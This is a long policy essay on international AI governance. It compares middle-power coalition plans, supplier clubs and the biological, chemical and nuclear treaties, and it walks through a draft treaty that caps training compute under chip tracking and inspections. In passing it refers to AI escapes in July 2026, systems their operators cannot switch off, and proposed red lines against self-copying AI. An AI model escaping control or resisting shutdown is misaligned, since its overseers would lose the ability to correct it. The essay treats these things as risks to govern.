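Intelligence is easier to withhold, though there is little sign that withholding it would change American behaviour. In autumn 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes on them, but the strikes continued. The United States could do far more harm in return by withholding its own intelligence, as Ukraine found when Washington stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week in March 2025.

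Allies might also use all this for conflicting purposes. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint mainly so that a country can keep access to frontier AI. They think this matters most if progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have most reason to restrict access. But a government that threatens to withhold memory chips unless it gets the newest model cannot easily use the same threat to stop that model from being built. In June, the allies' immediate complaint was too little access to Mythos.

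### Proposals for a middle-power agreement

In September 2026 several Western leaders began discussing AI controls by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, invited Canada's Mark Carney to join a plan for regulating AI, and that Carney agreed within ten minutes. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then published a two-page paper calling for human control of AI and suggesting a global supervisory regime. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

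As UN week opened, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). This is more than the G20 has ever asked for. But most of the countries that want binding rules have no frontier AI developers to apply them to.

A narrower proposal might be easier to carry out. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand information from companies about their unreleased models. The two held a summit in Montreal on 30 October, where they launched an "Alliance for the Future" and promised to coordinate in the G7 and G20, according to Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026). Companies would find a joint demand harder to ignore than separate ones. But if the White House told companies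 to refuse, Canada and the EU would have to decide whether to punish them for obeying their own government.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a stronger incentive. Democracies would let AI services into their markets only if the developers met verifiable safety standards, and would block uncertified agents at a kind of digital border. Companies would then compete on safety because they could not sell without it. The scheme relies on the coalition controlling the world's largest markets, so it would be much weaker without the United States. Like the AI Act, it would also miss models that companies never sell.

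The most ambitious published plan would start without the United States or China. Its members would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and accept inspections to prove their compliance. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If a non-member continued dangerous research, all members would respond in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

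The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain and Canada could meet the first condition together, since they produce a little over a fifth of world output. The population condition is much harder to meet, because those three have about 560 million people, and adding Japan, South Korea, Australia and Norway brings the total to roughly 770 million, or 9% of the world. Adding India would be enough. Without India, the coalition would need something like Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico together. China is courting developing countries too. García Herrero notes that in July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had called for a year earlier.

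The plan also assumes that its members' leaders are deeply convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone or leave one state permanently dominant. Without that conviction, the coalition could quickly lose members. Washington might offer South Korea relief from tariffs in return for leaving, and if South Korea accepted, the embargo would hurt the United States less and the remaining members more. Supporters of the plan suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They also concede that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was only a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get it first.

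At that point the plan would rely on the right of self-defence, which means threatening force against a nuclear-armed state. Few governments would find that threat credible, and it might start the war the agreement was meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by treating American and Chinese participation as essential, but the allies then have to wait for both countries to join.

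### The case for waiting

García Herrero thinks Europe has little choice. The EU has the most complete set of AI rules, but the United States and China have not adopted them and left Europe out of their discussion of AI in September. Without leverage, in her view, such rules are only "a customs regime for other people's technology". In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman likewise argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the United States and China, and that AI will make this worse.

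American preferences influence even the language of international meetings. Bello notes that Washington has pressed its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In October, a statement by the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used neither term and referred to "advanced intelligence technologies". If governments cannot agree with Washington on what to call AI, they are unlikely to limit it over American objections.

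Chatham House (2026) judged in March that the competing interests of states and companies make coordination "close to impossible" at present, and advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might change those interests. Preparing for such a crisis is a better reason for allies to work together now than the hope of forcing the leaders in AI to stop. If a crisis did make the United States and China willing to negotiate, they would need tests and inspection methods that somebody had already tried.

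The sceptics go too far if they mean that allies have no influence. Britain got its access to American models restored, and Europe can penalise companies that sell there. But allies can influence what companies disclose or sell much more easily than what they build.

### Two clubs of suppliers

Western countries have coordinated export controls before. From 1949 to 1994 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted what its members sold to the Soviet bloc. By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty. Officials met in Paris and agreed by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

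CoCom's enforcement was uneven. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the controls. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the equipment falsely. CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of a trading company that had helped arrange it, and in 1988 the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both manufacturers. Even close allies with a common enemy depended on a whistleblower to discover the violation and on the importance of the American market to punish it.

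Britain and its European allies have successfully defied Washington before. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan gave way in November. The episode suggests that European countries can stand together, but they were defending sales that their companies wanted to make. An AI embargo would require them to give up sales, and each country would be tempted to let the others bear the cost.

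The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer model for a limit on dangerous technology. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, but acting alone it only delayed India's programme. India finished a second Canadian-designed power reactor by itself, several years late.

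The main nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, then agreed common rules. Since 1992 members of their group have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Chip suppliers could similarly sell large numbers of AI chips only to buyers who let inspectors check how they use them, if the suppliers could track the chips after the sale.

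The nuclear rule does not apply to the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. The group can also make exceptions at the request of a powerful member. In 2008 the United States wanted to trade with India and persuaded the other members to exempt India from the rule, although Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had objected. The group has 48 members and decides by consensus, so any of those three could have blocked the exemption, but they gave way. A similar group for AI chips might slow a newcomer, but it would probably not restrict the two leaders, the United States and China.

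### What allies could start now

Britain and its allies can agree on common tests without anyone's permission. The nine network members that ran the last two joint exercises could divide the work, with one institute leading on biological weapons and another on cyberattacks, and accept each other's results. They could test every important open-weight model when it is released, including Chinese ones. They could also require companies that sell to their governments to submit models for testing, which would burden the companies less than a general law and give them a reason to cooperate.

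Allies would benefit from sharing incident reports even if American companies sent none. Suppose the same AI agent breaks into the networks of a hospital in Canada, a port in the Netherlands and a university in Japan. Each victim would see one odd intrusion, but a shared register would show that all three came from the same rented servers. In October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Allies could ask Washington to pass on the reports that concern them, and would have more to offer in exchange if they had their own.

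The allies' testing would bring the quickest benefit in joint defence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months. If AISI finds that a new closed model can break into a certain kind of network, its allies may have that long to repair their own before an open-weight model can do the same. AISI would need access to the closed model and would have to warn its allies promptly.

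The allies could also practise verification on each other. From 2007 Britain and Norway studied together how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to make one. They ran exercises with mock weapons, in which Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state. An AI version could use public supercomputers in Britain and Germany. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run among ordinary scientific work, and inspectors from the other country would try to find it. These machines are much smaller than the largest American data centres, but failures would do little harm and no company would have to expose its secrets.

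None of this would limit training in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power partly by its lack of a frontier developer, which leaves it unable to regulate models at the point of development. The allies could still forbid the most dangerous training on their own territory. That would restrain hardly anyone today, but if Washington and Beijing ever agreed a limit, companies could not escape it by moving to Canada or Norway.

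## Three weapons treaties as precedents

The Nuclear Suppliers Group supports a much larger agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. People who want limits on AI often cite that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that rival states can restrain a dangerous technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them the strongest precedents for AI rules with legal force and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention is the usual counterexample, because it has no inspectors and because the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, was violating it when it took effect.

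| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 | 1970 |
| What it bans | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | The same for chemical weapons, and their use | Acquiring nuclear weapons |
| Who is exempt | Nobody | Nobody | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China |
| Checks | None | Routine inspections; short-notice inspections, never used | Inspections, mainly of declared material |
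| Best-known violators | Soviet Union | Syria | Iraq, North Korea |
| What exposed them | A defector | Attacks on civilians | A lost war; plutonium samples |

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain had already given up its own and wanted to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union accepted a separate ban in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers viruses that nobody has made yet, so new science doesn't make it obsolete. But it also makes cheating hard to prove, because a laboratory can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb.

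Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, some under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. It could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to start.

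In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, some Western scientists believed them, and no other country had the right to inspect the plant. In October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, Britain and the United States got much better evidence of the Soviet weapons programme when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

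Even then, the American and British governments couldn't stop the programme. Their leaders and officials raised it with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and promised to close it, and Russia agreed to let foreign experts into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

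Leitenberg also describes an American blunder. After Nixon's announcement, the United States used a double agent to send Moscow false messages that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped that year. Leitenberg doubts that they influenced Soviet decisions. But a Soviet leader who believed them had no way to check them, so an honest state has a reason to want inspections of its own sites.

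Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed so far. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft protocol, partly because it thought the protocol would create a false impression that an international body could detect a weapons programme, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. A working group took up verification again, along with six other subjects. By the end of August 2026 it had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

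The convention has probably done some good. No government today admits to having biological weapons or defends their use. But *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) points out that deterrence, technical difficulties and the weapons' drawbacks may explain why nobody has used them on a mass scale.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons, including Russia and the United States, which held 95% of the declared stocks according to IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute.

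Like the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so a state cannot evade it by inventing a new poison. It also gives inspectors three lists of chemicals to work from. The first contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, and the other two cover ingredients that civilian industry uses more widely. Companies report what they make above certain amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the reports against the plants.

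Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have destroyed all of it, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. Workers in Kentucky dismantled the last rocket, which contained sarin, in July 2023. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction continuously. No other treaty of the three achieved as good a result, but the destruction took 26 years and depended on states being willing to give up their weapons.

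Members that suspect cheating have a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that any member can demand one at short notice, at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Six months earlier, Russia had declared its stockpile fully destroyed. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not ask it to inspect a Russian site.

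The detailed rules for these inspections would work badly for AI. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Traces of a nerve agent can survive four and a half days of hurried cleaning, but the operators of a data centre could delete the records of a training run in minutes. The state may also cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, which AI inspectors would need to see.

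Syria is the clearest case of cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened airstrikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, an achievement for a country at war. But it kept some back, and UN and OPCW investigators later found that government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in 2017, and the OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

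Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they needed a new government's help to resolve those doubts.

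### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places unequal obligations on its members. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

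A state declares its uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency takes the opening stock, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left and compares the result with what its inspectors measure. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Even plutonium is hard to count exactly. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and inspectors can measure that to within 1%, their uncertainty is 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so enough plutonium for ten bombs could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

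Iraq exploited a bigger gap in the inspections, which covered only what it had declared. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb and on several ways of enriching uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors discovered the scale of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to let them in. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, and lets them take environmental samples. States can choose whether to accept it.

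The inspectors did their job in North Korea. In 1992 their samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them further access and announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, but changed its mind before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but their objection has not led North Korea to give up any warheads.

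Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In March 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that there might be 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Of the countries that have gone nuclear since the treaty took effect, only North Korea had ever joined it. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined. The treaty is only partly responsible for the difference between Kennedy's numbers and today's, because he was describing a danger rather than making a careful forecast, and many countries had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. But the inspections let neighbours such as Brazil and Argentina stop worrying about each other's programmes.

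The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document at a review conference for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language about Iran, and Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under inspection. Before the conference, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Other countries may conclude from the attacks that cheating is risky, or that accepting inspectors gives them little protection.

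### What made agreement possible

Fear helped countries reach these agreements, especially on nuclear weapons. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke thinks such beliefs explain why states accepted inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. Chemical weapons had killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja, in Iraq, less than five years before the chemical treaty opened for signature.

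Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate about AI would fear it as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a 2023 warning signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China. But its signatories don't run governments. The escapes of July 2026 alarmed ministers but killed no one, and two months later Trump was still calling the larger danger a hoax. AI only partly meets this condition, though a worse accident could change that quickly.

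It also helped if the weapon wasn't much use. Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons, because they were slow and unpredictable and he had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In terms of the two games described earlier, racing alone was worth little to him. The Soviet leaders apparently valued it more, and they cheated.

Frontier AI fails this test badly, since armies and intelligence agencies want it for many purposes. Some of what people fear from it is much less useful to a state, though. No government gains from a chatbot that teaches strangers to make a virus, or from a system that its own operators can't switch off. Rivals would give up little by agreeing to require safeguards against those two things. But the ability to help a novice make a virus comes from the same general model that designs drugs and writes software, so they would give up a great deal by agreeing to limit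 how capable the model may be.

None of the three treaties made a leading power give up a weapon it thought it needed. The nuclear treaty exempted the leading powers from its ban. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer precedent for a limit on both the United States and China, because it restricted a developing technology on both sides of the Cold War. It lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush decided the United States needed missile defences and withdrew.

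Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, chose not to partly because the United States promised to defend them. Such promises are only as reliable as the country that makes them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia later invaded.

A country that leads in AI could promise its best defensive tools to countries that stay behind the frontier, for example to find and repair flaws in their hospitals' software. That might persuade Canada or Japan, although Washington's order in June to cut off foreign users of Mythos will have made them doubt such a promise. It would not help the two leaders, the United States and China, because no other country is strong enough to guarantee their safety. They would have to rely on checking each other's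 compliance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that existing treaties rely on physical measurements to check compliance, which trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles, one of which had a first stage very similar to that of a missile they still allowed. American inspectors could X-ray the containers leaving the Soviet factory to see which missile was inside. Researchers are trying to build a similar check for AI by working out what goes on inside a model, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

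AI chips are easier to count than AI capabilities but harder to track than plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that customs officers can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, whereas a smuggled chip emits no radiation. The paper treats the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of ingredients as a strong analogy for controlling chips. Inspectors can't ban chlorine, because it also purifies drinking water, but they can ask who is buying more unusual chemicals and why. A verifier could ask the same about large orders of AI chips.

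Commercial value is a more serious difference. The chemical industry supported the ban on chemical weapons, which affected few of its products. A limit on frontier AI would stop companies from building the next models they want to sell, and their investors and customers would press for exceptions. Nuclear technology had commercial value too, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries reactors under inspection. An AI treaty could let companies keep selling the models they already have. But many people who pay for those models would like more capable ones, whereas an electricity company that buys a reactor has no use for a bomb.

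The involvement of private companies need not prevent verification. In a normal year the OPCW inspects more than 200 industrial sites, many of them private, and rival governments accept this. Companies may even be easier to monitor than armies, because their staff change jobs and talk to journalists. But American drug companies were wary of the biological inspection protocol because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to protect. Inspectors also watched the last sarin rocket being destroyed, but they could never do the same for the last copy of a banned model, because software is easy to copy.

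The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how slowly treaties can take effect. States opened it for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and it came into force in April 1997. If governments signed an AI treaty with a fixed limit on training compute, better algorithms might keep tripling each year what a chip could do. After the same delay of four and a quarter years, a developer at the limit could then achieve about 3^4.25, or roughly 100, times as much as on the day of signing.

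Treaties can adapt, though usually not that fast. Members of the chemical convention added the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury to their first list 20 months after the attack, and the change took effect about six months later. Negotiators can also agree the principle first and the numbers later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer, as Finke notes, left the binding limits to a later protocol, which governments agreed in 1987. Delays in amending an AI treaty would matter less if a technical body could lower the limit every few months, but the United States and China would both have to trust that body.

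The best reply to the sceptics is that training a frontier model currently requires thousands of scarce chips in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, which would give AI inspectors a better start than the agency had in Iraq. Mauricio Baker studied the record of nuclear inspections in 2023 and concluded that "with certain preparations" the problems of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Those preparations include equipment and institutions that don't exist yet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) sees the growing interest in controlling hardware partly as an admission that traditional inspections may not work for AI.

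Baker's argument applies to chips and the buildings that hold them, so a treaty that limited training could borrow many of its checks from the nuclear inspectors. Research leaves far fewer traces. Scher, who wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and uses nothing else conspicuous. A treaty that also restricted research, as some supporters want, would face the problem that Britain raised in vain in its draft of the biological convention, and would probably depend just as heavily on defectors.

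## A draft treaty to halt the most advanced training, and milder limits

The fullest draft treaty covering both training and research is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published it in November 2025. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could easily kill everyone, so they want to stop the development of more capable general models, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models. Most governments and companies that want limits on AI would prefer something milder, but milder proposals all leave out dangers that this draft tries to cover.

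### What the draft would limit

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 operations. Developers need permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, but not for smaller ones. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models, because nobody can recall the ones that people have downloaded.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk only above a threshold ten times that ceiling. The drafters deliberately set the limits below the frontier because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing every year. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

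To enforce a limit on operations, governments have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a declared building that inspectors can enter. With 16 H100s it takes about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a cluster just small enough to avoid this requirement could train a small model but would need years to train an illegal one.

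Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared building, and a factory where they couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own factories and leave. Countries outside the agreement could expect to get neither chips nor machines, which is meant to make them join.

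The research rules cover work that would make general models more capable, allow training across many small undeclared clusters, or improve AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or finding drugs.

At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. They would decide by consensus, appoint the head of the technical body and have a veto over its decisions. They could add other members, but the draft doesn't promise Britain a seat. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. As long as the two countries agree, this is much faster than amending the Chemical Weapons Convention.

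A country could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or destroy them under supervision. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty. It's hard to see who could make the United States or China comply. The drafters mention a more drastic option, in which each country could install switches to permanently disable the other's clusters.

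### One data centre under the rules

Suppose Britain has joined, and a company near Cardiff owns 2,000 H100s, worth about $60 million at 2025 prices. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the British government must send the technical body the building's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It must update this register at least every 90 days. If the company wants to move some chips to Leeds, the government must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. The company can throw away broken chips only under supervision.

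The company still owns the chips and can use them for many things. A university with 20 H100s would probably be worse off, because it might have to move them into a building like this one and use them remotely.

The table shows some jobs the company might want to run. The times are based on the drafters' assumption that the chips work at half their maximum speed.

| Job | Operations | Time on 2,000 H100s | Treatment under the draft |
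|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing chatbot | No training | – | Allowed, if inspectors can confirm that it isn't training |
| Training a small model to read X-rays | 5 × 10^21 | 42 minutes | Allowed without approval |
| Training a customer service model | 5 × 10^22 | 7 hours | Needs approval in advance |
| Retraining an older open-weight model | 2 × 10^23 | 28 hours | Banned |
| Training a new general model | 2 × 10^24 | 12 days | Banned |
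| Training a large medical model | 2 × 10^24 | 12 days | Banned without a special exemption |

Before training the customer service model, the company must disclose all its code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its data. It may use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be in the building and approve the run in writing, so a Chinese official could stop a Welsh company from training a fairly ordinary model. The inspectors may not take any data away, but the company would have to trust them not to remember what they had seen.

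If the company locked the inspectors out, the British government would have to deal with that under its own laws, for example by seizing the chips. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off. If the government protected the company instead, any other member could complain. Britain would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then order an inspection, and Britain would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand the chips, call for sanctions and recommend "protective actions", which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes.

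The same refusal in Texas or Guizhou would be harder to deal with, because the council needs consensus to order an inspection or find a violation, so the United States and China could each block action against themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since an accused state can't refuse a challenge inspection. The drafters expect the two governments to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies, and any member with credible evidence could take protective action without waiting for the council. But the formal procedure would still be stricter on countries without a council seat, such as Britain, than on the United States or China.

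### What critics would say

A halt would forgo whatever better models would have achieved. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The drafters concede that a halt would sacrifice some benefits, but argue that existing models, specialised medical ones and exemptions would preserve many of them, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than any government accepts elsewhere. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who thinks a year or two of extra care would remove most of it, could reasonably decide that a halt of decades would sacrifice too many lives.

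Letting people keep today's models also assumes that those models are fairly harmless. That was easier to believe in August 2025, when the drafters judged that existing AI couldn't obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Since then, the share of Anthropic's research led by AI has risen above a quarter. Barnett (2026), one of the drafters, points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they will have to monitor much smaller clusters and what people do with them. A treaty signed in 2027 might therefore need to be more intrusive than the one Scher and his colleagues wrote.

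A regime that tracks chips and questions researchers could also help a government control its own people. The drafters accept this but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people more power than anyone has ever had. That is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live for a long time under controls meant to prevent a much less urgent danger. The draft also concentrates power by letting two governments decide what computing the rest of the world may do.

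Many scientists would find the research limits the hardest part to accept. The drafters say they dislike these limits too, but that without them better algorithms would soon make the ceiling on training useless. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the rules would directly affect few people. Scher has since written that penalties could include prison, and guesses that research effort at the frontier would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. As precedent, the drafters cite a 1946 American law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used it to try to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows whether the law is constitutional. A ban on publishing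 algorithms would raise the same constitutional question for many more people.

The provision for military strikes is the most alarming part of the draft. Members promise not to treat a measured strike on an illegal AI project as a provocation. The drafters argue that an open threat deters better than a vague one, and that written rules can prevent abuse. A state that attacks must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Like the threat of force in the middle-power plan, this threat is hardly credible against the United States or China, though it is more credible against a smaller country if both of them support it.

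The drafters do not claim that governments are ready to sign. They outline a series of steps, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids or hospitals. The two countries would then open secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems, and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September would fit into this plan, but neither government has promised the reports or the announcements.

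Support for slowing down has grown since the draft came out. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories asked for the option to slow down, but did not call for a slowdown yet or for a halt.

### Red lines and tests before release

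A capability red line would ban any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, however little computing power was used to train it. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed several, including bans on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and on systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left, governments have not done so.

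Red lines are attractive because they address the danger directly and would not affect most products. Scher and his colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

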